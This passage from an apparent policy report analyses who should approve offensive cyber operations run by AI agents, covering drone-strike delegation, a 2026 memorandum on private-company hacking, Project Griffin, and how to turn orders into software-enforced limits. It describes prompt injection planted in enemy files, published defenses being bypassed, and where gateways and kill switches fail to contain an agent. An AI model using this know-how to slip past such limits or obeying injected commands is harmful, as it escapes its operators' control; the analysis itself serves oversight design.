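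This shows that Pentagon leaders regard delegation as a way to keep a project moving without a new law. But the powers they want to discuss with Congress concern acquisition and the kinds of work an armed service does. The mission statement covers unmanned systems and does not mention cyber operations, and nothing in the memo would let the new command approve a cyberattack. Gathering programs under a single general is, if anything, centralization.

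### What happened when drone-strike approvals moved down

Drone strikes are a useful comparison because two presidents placed approval at different levels. President Obama's May 2013 guidance covered strikes on terrorism suspects outside areas of active fighting. Lawyers and senior officials from several departments reviewed each person the military or the CIA wanted to kill. If the officials agreed, the head of the agency concerned could approve the strike and notify the President. The President decided disputed cases and any case involving an American. The guidance also required a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and "near certainty" that no civilian would be hurt.

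President Trump replaced this guidance in October 2017 with his *Principles, Standards, and Procedures*, which the government released in redacted form in 2021. Under the new rules, the White House reviewed plans for whole countries, and commanders could choose targets under an approved plan without sending each one to Washington. Targets no longer had to pose an imminent threat. An agent working under a campaign approval would have similar freedom to choose targets.

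According to military figures, strikes in Somalia rose from roughly 14 in 2016 to 35 in 2017 and 63 in 2019. Much of the 2017 increase came before the new rules, so the rules alone don't explain it. That March, Trump had already exempted parts of Somalia from Obama's guidance by treating them as an area of active hostilities. In Yemen, where he made a similar exemption, strikes reached 131 in 2017 and then fell to 36 in 2018, the first full year under the new rules. Delegation probably made more strikes possible, but the number also depended on the war and on what commanders wanted.

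There is also little evidence that more strikes produced a better result. The militant group al-Shabaab still controlled much of southern Somalia when Trump left office in 2021. It might have controlled more without the strikes, but there is no way to test that.

How well civilians were protected depended heavily on the details of the country plans. The New York Times reported in 2021 that some plans kept the "near certainty" standard for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" for adult men. A weaker rule in a plan applies to every strike made under that plan, much as a weak limit on an AI agent applies to every copy of the agent. Review at the top is still valuable when approval moves down the chain of command, but reviewers need to read the exceptions in each plan.

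Headquarters was also slow to learn of mistakes. US Africa Command long said its strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians. In April 2019 it acknowledged that a strike a year earlier had killed two, and said its headquarters hadn't known because of a reporting error. In a cyber operation, where the damage may be invisible from outside, such an error could go unnoticed for much longer. A Secretary who delegates approvals should therefore insist on regular reports of results, and take the authority back if the reports stop.

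The rules also changed with each administration. President Biden required White House approval again in 2021, and President Trump loosened the rules once more in 2025. A drone pilot can read new rules before the next flight, but an agent launched onto an air-gapped network under the old rules would keep following them. Any approval for such an agent therefore needs an end date that the agent itself can check.

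The comparison with drone strikes is limited because a missile hits one place and can't copy itself, and drone crews could usually watch a target for hours before firing. Drone strikes are also meant to kill people, while most cyber operations are not. A Secretary could reasonably delegate approval of some cyber operations more freely than approval of drone strikes, although probably not for operations that might spread.

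### Where to place a decision

A planner deciding which level of command approves an operation should consider whether anyone can undo its effects, how much political trouble it could cause, how familiar the target is, and how much time there is.

Reversibility is the easiest factor to judge. Disconnecting a military machine is easy to undo, but wiping a foreign server may not be, especially if nobody knows whether its owner kept backups.

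To assess political consequences, planners can start with the ratings already in a concept of operations. Under the notification law, a medium or high probability of political retaliation helps make an operation sensitive. A Secretary could adopt a rule that any medium or high rating, for retaliation or the other listed risks, keeps approval at the Secretary's level or above. The law doesn't require this, because it governs notice to Congress. If an operation uses an AI agent, planners should rate the worst route the agent's limits allow, not the route they expect it to take.

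Novelty matters because the first attack on a new kind of target raises questions that later ones may not. The Secretary might approve the first operation against a militia's payment servers, read the damage assessment, and let a component commander approve the next five. If the militia then moves its payments to a public bank, that is a new kind of target, and the decision should go back to the Secretary. The same applies when planners want to use a new agent or an updated model against a familiar target.

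These three criteria should determine who decides, and the time available should mostly determine when. The table below shows the militia example at a slightly later point.

| Decision | Suggested level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an infected US military machine | Agent, under a component commander's standing order | Easy to undo |
| Postpone an approved attack by a night | Team leader | Delay adds no new target or effect |
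| Wipe another server of a kind the Secretary has approved | Component commander | Familiar target, but hard to undo |
| Disable the server at the friendly country's phone company | Secretary, after consulting other departments | An ally could object |
| Attack a government's network for the first time | President | Both new and political |

Placing approval too low can also create a legal problem, because a secret military cyber operation is automatically exempt from the covert action rules only if the President or the Secretary authorized it. A component commander can choose among servers of an approved kind because the Secretary has already authorized attacks on them, but a commander who approves a new secret operation needs a higher authorization that covers it.

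Sometimes the right official can't answer in time. Suppose the phone company's server will disappear in two hours and the Secretary is on a plane. The Secretary could have named the head of Cyber Command beforehand as a substitute for that target and that night. The substitute would need to know about the bases and the planned raid, or the approval would be faster only because it ignored facts that mattered. If nobody with those facts is available, Cyber Command should usually forgo the operation. Exceptions make sense when waiting would lead to deaths, and the Secretary can define those in advance too.

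## Using private companies' agents under the August 2026 memorandum

The presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026, opened a second route for American cyberattacks, outside the military, through vetted companies working for the Justice and Homeland Security departments. This delegation is separate from NSPM-13 and does not change the military's authority. The memorandum's text is public except for a classified annex, so outsiders can check how an AI agent would fit under it.

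### Who approves, and what must be in writing

The program belongs to the National Coordination Center, which grew out of a 2025 executive order on immigration. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets each of the two executive directors approve their own department's operations after coordinating with the other. Both probably have to sign, because the directors must review every operations package, though the approval rule alone might let one go ahead over the other's objection.

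The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, point out that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone more senior could approve one. The word "likely" is also imprecise. If planners estimate a one in ten chance that an agent will disable a hospital, a death is possible but arguably not likely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* finds no test for lesser harms, such as damage to a cloud service that criminals share with ordinary customers.

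The requirement for written approval extends to surveillance. On this point the program is stricter than section 394, which accepts an oral approval.

Who does the hacking is less clear. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the directors can approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that federal employees will carry them out. Other passages describe the companies conducting operations themselves. If an FBI employee launches a company's agent, the company is a supplier, much like the firm the Army picked for ECHOTRIBBLE. If the company's own staff launch it, a private employee is doing a job that someone in the chain of command would do in the military.

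The operating procedures should answer this question. The directors had 60 days to write them, until October 11. On October 15 the government was still looking for people to lead the program and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Neither department appears to have published the procedures by early December. They could exist in secret, since parts of them must follow the classified annex. If they don't exist, nobody can approve an operation yet, because the memorandum makes compliance with them a condition of approval.

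### The claimed basis in section 1030(f)

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, at 18 U.S.C. 1030, makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorization, even if the computer belongs to a criminal. Subsection (f) exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The memorandum cites section 1030 without mentioning subsection (f), but it describes the program in nearly the same words as that exemption. Mayer Brown concludes that the memorandum's drafters borrowed the wording from it.

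The exemption covers an agency's activity, and no court has squarely decided whether a company working for the agency shares it. Cooper and Chertoff explain that judges have had little reason to address the question because law enforcement has usually disrupted criminal networks with a court order or alongside foreign partners. In 2020, for example, a Virginia court let a technology company disrupt TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals rented for attacks. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* reports that the operation eliminated 94 percent of TrickBot's servers.

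Subsection (f) also removes a prohibition without granting any power. The activity must already be "lawfully authorized", so the departments need authority from another source. A criminal investigation clearly gives the FBI grounds to gather evidence about a gang, but it is less clear why an investigation would let the FBI, or a company it hires, wipe the gang's servers. The government might rely on the President's constitutional powers or on the two departments' protective duties, but it has not publicly said which.

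Using an AI agent weakens the argument from subsection (f). As long as the agent does what the directors approved, the government can plausibly call the operation its own. If the agent gets around its limits, Cooper and Chertoff argue, it is by definition operating outside government supervision. The exemption might then cover an attack on one server but not an attack on another a few seconds later. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a person intended the unauthorized access or damage, so losing the exemption wouldn't automatically make anyone a criminal.

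### An agent that finds a new server

The memorandum's public text does not exclude AI agents from the program, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* observes. It directs the National Coordination Center to use automation to "streamline Program elements". Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) reads this as encouragement to automate, but the sentence appears in a paragraph about improving the program's procedures, so it may refer only to faster paperwork and not to automated hacking.

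Suppose a company proposes to disable three foreign servers that a ransomware gang uses to negotiate with its victims, and the directors approve the proposal in writing. The company's agent disables the first server and finds the address of a fourth in that server's settings. The gang could use the fourth server to rebuild the other three within an hour. Whether the agent may act against it depends on what "written approval" means.

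On the strictest reading, the fourth server needs its own package. The agent can't log in to look around, because that would be surveillance, which also requires approval. It has to stop, and the gang may be operating again by morning.

A looser reading lets the directors approve a description, such as any server outside the United States that runs the gang's negotiation software. The public text doesn't forbid this, but the procedures must include standard templates for identifying targets, which suggests that companies were expected to say which computers they meant.

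The directors might also approve an attack on the gang in general and let the agent choose which servers to attack. This would be hard to reconcile with the memorandum, which requires them to give the company written "direction" as well as approval. An approval that leaves the targets to the agent contains very little direction. Federal policy also limits how far contractors can perform "inherently governmental functions", and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how much discretion a company may use within an approved operation. Deciding whose server to destroy looks like a governmental function, and if a company's employees may not make that decision, the company shouldn't be able to delegate it to software.

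The best solution is probably two packages. The first would authorize surveillance of the gang's network and describe the kinds of server fairly broadly, and the agent could spend several days exploring. It would find the fourth server before anyone had disabled the first. The company would then list all four in a second package, for the effects operation, so the directors would know what they were approving. The definition of surveillance allows this because it includes collecting information for later attacks. The gang might move while the directors read the second package, but an attack on a criminal business rarely has to happen within seconds.

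Suppose the fourth server is in Virginia. Foreign criminals can rent American servers, and the procedures must ensure that activity aimed at a US person, or otherwise raising constitutional questions, gets any necessary authorization, including a judge's if required, before the directors approve it. A company that discovers it has accidentally entered a computer in the United States must stop, limit what collected information it keeps, and immediately notify the National Coordination Center, which tells the Justice Department. This duty begins only when the company discovers the mistake. A human operator might notice the server's address before logging in, but an agent could enter and wipe the server in seconds, and the company might not find out until the next morning.

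### How the two routes compare

| | Military route | Company route |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The Secretary of Defense, or whoever the Secretary may delegate to | Two executive directors, from Justice and Homeland Security |
| Targets | Whatever the secret delegation allows, including foreign states | Foreign cybercrime groups that no government wholly runs |
| Oversight | Chain of command and military discipline | Contract, vetting and a yearly evaluation |
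| Liability | Federal law generally protects operators from personal lawsuits over official work | Victims may sue the company, and it may forfeit a bond |
| Reporting | Congress, within 48 hours if the operation is sensitive | Two White House officials, by February 8, 2027, and then yearly |

The rules for using private companies are stricter about approval than about what happens afterward. A commander can order a soldier to stop and discipline one who doesn't, but the government controls a company mostly through a contract. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, though *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* warns that the memorandum doesn't define the "non-compliance" that would make a company forfeit it. Losing $1 million would hardly affect a large contractor, but a small one might not survive it.

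Lawsuits may worry companies more. According to Cooper and Chertoff, the Supreme Court recently held, in a case about the military contractor Fluor, that contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct it did not specifically order or authorize. A company whose agent wipes the wrong server would therefore have trouble using the directors' signed approval as a defense. That gives the company good reason to ask for a precise approval and to limit what its agent can do. It could also tempt the company to ask for an approval so vague that it covers almost anything.

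### What companies could add

Companies already do much of the work behind government hacking. They have long sold the government tools, access to networks, and effects within their own infrastructure, according to CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*. By April 2026 contractors were bidding for more of this business, though many were unsure where defense ended and offense began, according to Defense One (2026). The administration had also been vague about that boundary. Soon after the White House published its cyber strategy in March, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop. The August memorandum came close to authorizing that, although its defenders can argue that the government will run the campaign and the companies will work for it.

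The argument for using companies is mostly about scale. The White House's *Fact Sheet* puts Americans' reported losses to cybercrime in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. Many of the criminals are unsophisticated and numerous, so pursuing them is a poor use of Cyber Command's scarce specialists, but a company with a good AI agent might be well suited to the work. CSIS adds that some large companies have intelligence almost as good as a government's, and that the program could open a stagnant market to small firms with unusual skills. Supporters also think courts are a poor substitute, and Steptoe argues that judges probably lack the speed and technical expertise to approve cyber operations.

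The program may not produce more operations. Mayer Brown notes that the memorandum provides no new money and that the government could already hire contractors for this work. If companies use agents to find targets, the two directors could easily become the bottleneck.

### Objections and replies

The memorandum presumes that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly run by one unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A group that takes money or occasional orders from a state can therefore still be a target. This definition is narrower than CSIS's reading, under which the memorandum forbids operations against any state-associated group. The difference matters most in Russia, where the line between criminal hackers and the government is hard to draw, according to *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A company that meant to attack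 a gang could hit something Russian intelligence relied on.

Defenders of the presumption can answer that without it, criminals could gain protection just by hinting at ties to the Kremlin. CSIS estimates that establishing a group's ties to a state can take months, by which time the chance to act may be gone. Deconfliction with other agencies may also reveal connections that the company doesn't know about. These replies are reasonable for a group that officials have discussed beforehand, but they don't help with a server that an agent finds at night, because the presumption concerns who controls the gang and doesn't show that the server belongs to it. CSIS recommends giving companies a list of permitted targets, which would suit agents particularly well.

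Other critics worry about the companies' financial incentives. Jason Kitka, a former Cyber Command official, called the memorandum "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats", according to CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo*. Companies can make commercial agreements to get threat information from other businesses, then propose operations against those threats to the government. A company that earns money from each operation has a reason to find more threats, and an AI agent could let it draft hundreds of proposals cheaply. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) describes compensation as still "to be determined", so the incentive may be weaker than Kitka fears. The directors can also reject proposals, and companies must disclose their commercial agreements. Paying companies a fixed fee, whether or not the directors approve an attack, would remove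 much of the problem.

The risk of foreign prosecution is harder to remove. Section 1030(f) is an exception to an American statute, so it doesn't bind a German prosecutor. An employee whose agent wiped a server in Frankfurt might be arrested on holiday years later. The company may also have offices and customers in the country whose law it broke.

Criminals and foreign hackers could retaliate as well. Crowell & Moring recall that when the US government disrupted Flax Typhoon, a China-based hacking operation, the hackers responded by flooding their opponent with traffic, and stopped only when they learned that the opponent was the FBI. Hackers might not back down from a private company.

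CSIS wants Congress to give participating companies blanket legal protection initially and review it after a year, and the FBI to plan for protecting their staff. It also suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. The pilot is probably more useful than the legal protection, because Congress can't bind foreign courts. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey expects that executives at companies able to act at scale will not accept such ill-defined risks. If he is right, the program may mostly attract smaller firms, which have less to lose but are also less able to pay for an agent's mistakes.

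Congress may hear little about these operations. The 48-hour rule covers military operations, and the public text of the memorandum requires no report to Congress. The departments would probably argue that they don't need a presidential finding because the covert action statute has an exception for traditional law enforcement activities, though it is debatable whether hiring a company to wipe foreign servers qualifies as one.

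Congressional committees can still demand documents and withhold money, and other reporting laws may apply when intelligence agencies take part. But CSIS notes that the homeland security, judiciary and intelligence committees could each claim jurisdiction over the program, so all of them could easily miss something. Just Security proposes notifying these committees and the defense and foreign affairs committees whenever officials decide whether an AI system is fit for the program, and whenever an agent exceeds its limits. The directors could write both requirements into the procedures without a new law.

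## Writing limits that software can enforce

Before a soldier or contractor launches an AI agent, someone has to turn the written approval into limits on what the agent can do. An experienced human team can work with an instruction such as "avoid civilian systems" because its members will discuss doubtful cases and ask a lawyer. A program that must allow or block an action within milliseconds needs a much more exact instruction, and nobody can make every part of an approval that exact.

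### What software can and can't check

Each part of an approved scope raises some questions that software can answer exactly, some that it can only estimate, and some that a person has to judge.

| Part of the scope | Software can check | Software can estimate | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Is this address on the list? | Does an unlisted server belong to the group? | Does a supporter of the group count as a member? |
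| Places | Is the address in a permitted range? | Which country is the machine in? | Is an outage in a third country acceptable? |
| Permitted effects | Which command did the agent send? | How long will the outage last? | Would a temporary outage be enough? |
| Methods | Which tool and version is the agent using? | Will defenders capture the tool? | Is the target worth losing the tool? |
| Collateral damage | How many machines has the agent changed? | What else depends on them? | Does a server also serve a hospital, and is the harm proportionate? |
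| Duration | Has the time run out? | Will the effect end on time? | Does the operation still make sense? |
| Conditions for stopping | Has a stop order arrived? | Has anyone noticed the agent? | Have events abroad changed the case for attacking? |

Even the exact checks take work to write. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives the example of a security firm that sends an agent to test a client's websites. The client's letter permits tests on every subdomain of one web address, using only two kinds of request that read pages. Before software can enforce this, someone has to convert the names into numerical addresses and ports, the numbered channels on a machine. If the software also checks the steps beneath each request, such as looking up an address, the rules must allow those steps too, even though they aren't in the letter. The conversion can also widen what the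 client permitted, because unrelated businesses often share one numerical address, and a rule that permits the address could let the agent test another business's website.

Duration is probably the easiest limit to enforce. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) describes access rules that depend on the time of day or the project. But planners can't assume that every rule system supports time limits. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* calls time windows operationally important yet leaves them out of the core of its formal model. The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast its deadline, since a server it shuts down at 4:59 will still be down when its authority expires at 5:00.

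An estimate becomes a limit when someone sets a threshold for it. For instance, an order could let the agent act only if it is at least 95 percent sure that a server belongs to the hostile group. Suppose it attacks 40 servers, is exactly 95 percent sure of each, and makes its errors independently. On average, it would hit two servers that don't belong to the group, and the chance of hitting at least one would be 87 percent. An official might accept that risk for a brief outage but not for erasing data, so the approving official should set the threshold, not a programmer. The calculation also assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate, which is doubtful on a network unlike any it has encountered.

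Proportionality is harder to express as a threshold. In the law of armed conflict, it means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Dotterrer and colleagues note that this law relies on human reason, but they also cite research suggesting that agents can sometimes comply with it without a human in the loop, and may avoid mistakes that people make under stress. That may well be true of recognizing a protected site, but it is less convincing for proportionality, because the agent seldom knows how much an attack would help the wider campaign.

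The practical solution is for a person to make the judgment beforehand and record it as a numerical limit, such as at most six servers for at most four hours. Software can enforce that limit exactly, but it can't detect when events have made the limit too loose.

Software will often be wrong about whether a server also supports a hospital, even though this is a question of fact. The hospital might rent the server through a billing company, so that nothing on it looks medical. An analyst can compare the agent's findings with other intelligence or ask someone who knows the country. If doubt remains, an official has to decide whether to accept it. If the official refuses, software can enforce that decision by leaving the server off the list of permitted targets.

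### Instructions to the model and limits outside it

The simplest way for operators to limit an agent is to add an instruction, such as "Do not touch medical systems", to the text that its model reads. The model will usually follow the instruction, which can cover situations that nobody listed. But the model may misinterpret it, give it too little weight, or follow someone else's instruction instead.

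This last problem is especially serious in an attack. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, a language model processes everything it reads as one stream of text, so it has no principled way to separate commands from material it should only read. In prompt injection, someone hides commands in that material. An agent exploring a foreign network reads files that the enemy wrote, and one of them could contain a forged message from the agent's commander.

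Developers have made progress against prompt injection. Dotterrer and colleagues cite an internal test in which such attacks succeeded only 1 percent of the time. But at that rate, an agent facing 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of obeying at least one. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past 12 published defenses with success rates above 90 percent.

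To reduce the damage, the "Agents Rule of Two" recommends against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the power to take consequential actions all at once. An offensive agent tends to need all three, because it carries secret tools, reads the enemy's files and breaks things. Planners could get closer to the rule by dividing the work. One agent would explore and report what it found, but would have no means of causing an effect. A simple program that never reads the enemy's files would cause the effect on servers that a person had approved.

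Limits outside the model work even if someone has fooled it. They include:

- restricted credentials, so the agent can log in only to certain accounts
- network rules that block its traffic to any other address
- a list of permitted actions, enforced by a separate program that refuses everything else

*Sapien* (2026) describes a system of this kind for ordinary office agents. The system writes a policy for one task before the agent starts, then checks every action the agent proposes and carries out only those the policy allows. Writing the policy first matters because the agent may later read something an outsider has planted. Sapien uses a language model to write the policy, but for a cyberattack a person would need to write it, or at least read and sign it.

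These systems also differ in what they do after refusing an action. Sapien returns the refusal to the agent so that it can correct itself without constantly interrupting the user. IronCurtain, an open-source tool, can also send a request to a person for approval, according to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026). An offensive agent probably needs both options. It could correct a mistyped address without telling anyone, but a commander would want to know if it had tried thirty times to reach a bank.

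A permitted action should be small enough to judge by itself. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses elementary acts, such as restarting a program or isolating a stream of traffic, and rates each for how critical and how reversible it is. A commander can assess "stop this program" but not "run any command on this server", which covers everything from reading the time to erasing the disk.

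Limits enforced outside the model are also stronger evidence that the scope will hold. A reviewer can read a list of six addresses and know that the program will refuse all others. A model that obeyed "attack only these six servers" in a thousand tests might still disobey the next time, particularly if an enemy is trying to mislead it. The evidence is good only if the agent can't bypass or change the limits. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) therefore calls for enforcement that nobody can tamper with, and for logs that reveal any attempt to alter them.

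Restricting credentials limits an offensive agent less than an office agent. An office agent without a password for the payroll system normally can't open it, but an offensive agent is meant to get into systems it has no permission to use. Planners should therefore rely more on limits the agent can't overcome, such as a gateway on the US side that carries all of its traffic and drops anything addressed to an unlisted server. The gateway can't control what happens beyond a listed server, which might connect to others.

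On an air-gapped network, there is no such gateway, and any limit has to travel with the agent. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules through a computer's operating system, including rules that depend on earlier events, such as which program started another. This could help control an agent's copies on American computers, but on an enemy's computer, the enemy controls the operating system. Planners for a system like ECHOTRIBBLE could instead put a fixed check in the program that causes the damage, much as Stuxnet's builders did, and prevent the language model from rewriting that check. This would be harder if the agent builds a new version of itself for every device.

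An agent can also follow every rule and still leave out a better option. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) observes that rule-based systems usually check an agent's final proposals, not how it chose them. An agent could offer a commander two permitted ways to disable a server, both causing long outages, without having looked for a less disruptive one, and the rules would not reveal the omission. A commander who wants the least disruptive method has to ask for a comparison, and someone has to check that it is complete.

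### Project Griffin

The Army's Project Griffin is the best public example of limits on a military cyber agent. It is defensive and acts on the Army's own networks. It grew out of the April 2026 exercise with technology companies, after which the Army's Brandon Pugh identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, according to AFCEA.

In August the Army asked companies to build the project's main component, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. It would read alerts from the Army's sensors, separate real threats from false alarms, and respond. The Army received more than 100 submissions. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reported in late October that the Army had chosen Amazon Web Services and the technology firm World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. A unit of Army Cyber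 Command called Task Force Secure will run it. Most public details come from the Army's request, so they show what the Army wants rather than what the companies have built.

IRON would act through existing security tools, which the Army calls policy enforcement points. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* names Microsoft Defender and Tychon, a tool for managing computers, as examples. Microsoft says that since 2023 Defender has been able to isolate computers, disable compromised accounts and block malicious addresses automatically. If IRON flags a computer as infected, it can send Defender a request to isolate it, so IRON doesn't need unrestricted access to the computer itself. The Army can limit IRON by choosing which requests Defender will accept, provided IRON has no other access to the computer.

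It is less clear what would check IRON's decisions. The NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* describes a central decision point that evaluates access requests against written policies. IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* describes IRON as both analyzing an alert's context and enforcing the policies. If one language model did both, an attacker who fooled it could get a bad action both proposed and approved. The Army would be safer if ordinary software checked IRON's proposals before they reached the enforcement points.

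#### Tiers of autonomy

The Army wants administrators to be able to set, adjust and audit "confidence thresholds" that determine the level of response. Its request also mentions higher tiers of autonomous action, but public accounts don't define the tiers or give any thresholds. As a hypothetical example, IRON might open a ticket for an analyst if its confidence that an attack is occurring is below 70 percent, block one address for 15 minutes at 70 to 90 percent, and isolate the whole computer above 90 percent.

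Adjustable thresholds let the Army start cautiously, but an administrator who lowers the top threshold from 90 to 60 percent gives IRON more authority without anyone signing a new order. The required audit of the thresholds would reveal this afterward. As with an agent's other limits, only the approving official or someone more senior should be able to loosen a threshold.

The same concern applies to Army Cyber Command's other agents. According to DefenseScoop, Lieutenant General Eubank said in October that none of them had yet strayed, and that the command was asking "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" Reducing them gradually is sensible if each reduction follows good results. But the agents began in a sandbox under close supervision, so their record is limited evidence of how they would behave with more freedom.

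#### The seven functions

IRON's commands would cover seven functions at first, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop names only those two, but IC News also mentions isolating computers, which is probably another of the seven. A short list is a strong limit if the software refuses everything that isn't on it.

The functions still carry different risks. A temporary block expires by itself, but a patch changes a machine's software and might break a program that depends on that software. On a computer that manages ammunition deliveries, an untested patch could do more harm than the intruder. The Army could reasonably let IRON block addresses on its own long before letting it install patches on its own.

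#### Stopping and reversing

The Army also wants a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds. The switch can't stop an action that has already happened, so if IRON isolated computers half a second after deciding to, there would be almost nothing pending to stop. The switch is useful only if high-tier actions wait in a queue, or if IRON plans a long series of them. A 30-second wait would let an operator cancel an obvious mistake, but it would also give an attacker 30 more seconds.

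An "undo" function would reverse the commands IRON sends to the enforcement points. It could lift a block or reconnect a computer, but it couldn't recover the messages a unit missed while the computer was offline. Reversing a patch would reopen the flaw it closed. IRON must also automatically record every action by creating or updating a service ticket, which gives administrators a list of what to reverse.

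If these features work, they make Griffin a fairly good candidate for pre-authorization. There will be pressure to use Griffin less cautiously. According to Axios, participants in the April exercise discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate fully, and Eubank warned that merely augmenting people would leave the Army further behind than it believed.

### What would not carry over to foreign networks

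Much of the control in Griffin's case comes from the Army's ownership of the network, so Griffin does not prove that the military can control agents that carry out autonomous attacks.

| Feature of Griffin | Why it works at home | Problem abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement points | The Army installs and controls them | The target's owner controls the machines |
| Stop command | The Army can keep a connection to IRON | The agent may be out of contact |
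| Undo function | An administrator can reconnect a computer | The attacker may have lost access, and wiped data may be gone for good |
| Knowledge of the network | Staff can ask what a machine does | Analysts have to infer it |
| Record of every action | The Army wants a full record | A record could expose the operation |

According to the U.S. Army, the exercise that led to Griffin covered the problem of old systems and dissimilar networks, so even at home some machines may lack a suitable enforcement point. But an administrator can visit those machines, which is rarely possible in a hostile country.

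Some of Griffin's features could carry over to offensive agents. Cyber Command could give an agent a short list of permitted effects, require a minimum level of confidence, and hold each action in a queue while the agent stayed in contact. It could also prefer effects that wear off by themselves, because nobody would need to get back into the target system to reverse them.

The Army's request covers only its own part of the Pentagon's network, so Griffin is not an offensive project, even though Pugh repeated the White House strategy's phrase about using agentic AI for "disruption" as well as defense when the Army announced the two companies. Anyone who later wanted to use IRON abroad would need a different approval and mostly different limits.

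### A worked order

Suppose a fictional group called Kestrel has been attacking American water utilities, and the Secretary of Defense receives this draft order:

> Between 0100 and 0500 on March 14, Task Force Cedar will use an AI agent to neutralize the Kestrel group's command servers in Country A. The agent may use approved tools and existing access. It will avoid damage to civilian services and keep any disruption proportionate. It will stop if the group detects it or if the situation changes significantly.

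A human team could probably carry this out sensibly. The table lists what someone would have to settle before software could enforce it, assuming all the agent's traffic passes through a gateway Cyber Command controls.

| Words in the order | What they leave open | Who resolves it | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Between 0100 and 0500" | Whose time zone? May the outage last past 0500? | Planners for the time zone, the Secretary for the outage | The gateway opens and closes on Country A's time, and each outage lasts at most four hours |
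| "an AI agent" | Which version? May it copy itself? | The task force commander for the version, the Secretary for copying | One tested version, with no copies |
| "neutralize" | Stop the servers for a while, or delete what is on them? | The Secretary | The agent may stop Kestrel's control program and delete nothing |
| "command servers" | Which suspected servers count? | Intelligence analysts | A list of servers |
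| "in Country A" | Does this mean the machine or its owner? | Lawyers advise, the Secretary decides | Only machines that analysts have located in Country A |
| "approved tools and existing access" | May the agent use a password it finds at 0200? | The head of Cyber Command | Two named tools, and only passwords issued before launch |
| "avoid damage to civilian services" | Always, or only where possible? | The Secretary, after hearing from analysts and lawyers | No server with a known civilian use |
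| "proportionate" | How much disruption is acceptable? | The Secretary, with legal advice | At most six servers, each disrupted once |
| "if the group detects it" | What counts as detection? What does stopping involve? | Operators propose, the commander decides | A list of warning signs, after which the agent finishes its current command and disconnects |
| "if the situation changes significantly" | Which changes matter? | The commander, during the operation | The gateway closes unless the commander renews permission every 30 minutes |

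"Neutralize" is the most dangerous word in the draft because, as in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents that Biddle obtained, it could mean anything from a temporary outage to deletion. Without further guidance, a programmer might include a deletion command just because the tool has one. The programmer would then have made a decision that belongs to the Secretary, and perhaps nobody else would notice.

The target list depends on several of the answers. Suppose analysts suspect nine servers but can link only eight of them to Kestrel. One of the eight is in neighboring Country B, and another also handles orders for a chain of pharmacies. Excluding those two leaves six. If the Secretary wanted to include the pharmacies' server anyway, someone would have to explain what the extra disruption would achieve and how many people might go without medicine, because no software setting could determine either.

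The location rule is less precise than it looks because databases that match IP addresses to countries contain errors, and a cloud company can move a customer's files overnight. The analysts should confirm each location shortly before launch and give the gateway a list of servers, so that the agent never has to work out which country it is in.

The gateway can only partly enforce the rule about passwords. It can supply the approved passwords without showing them to the agent. But once the agent has logged in to a listed server, it might find another password there and use it to reach a machine that the gateway can't monitor. An instruction not to do this would help, but planners should tell the Secretary that this part of the scope depends partly on the agent following that instruction.

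"Stop" needs as careful a definition as "neutralize". An agent that disconnects halfway through a command could leave a server in a worse state than if it had finished the command or never started it. Operators should draft the stopping procedure because they know which commands are safe to interrupt. But the commander has to accept the risk that the agent will stay connected for a few more seconds.

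At 0130 on the night of the operation, the agent finds a tenth server that could restore the other six and sends a request to stop it. The gateway rejects the request because the server isn't on the list, even if attacking it would be a good idea. The commander can ask the Secretary to add it.

At 0215, the agent finds a clinic's appointment records that the analysts had missed on the fourth server. The server is on the list, and the effect and time are permitted, so the gateway would allow the attack. Only an instruction telling the agent to stop and ask when it sees signs of civilian use could prevent the attack, and only if it recognized the records as such a sign. Planners should write that instruction, but they shouldn't count it as a limit that software enforces, because the agent would still be able to attack.

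## Reviewing and testing an agent before release

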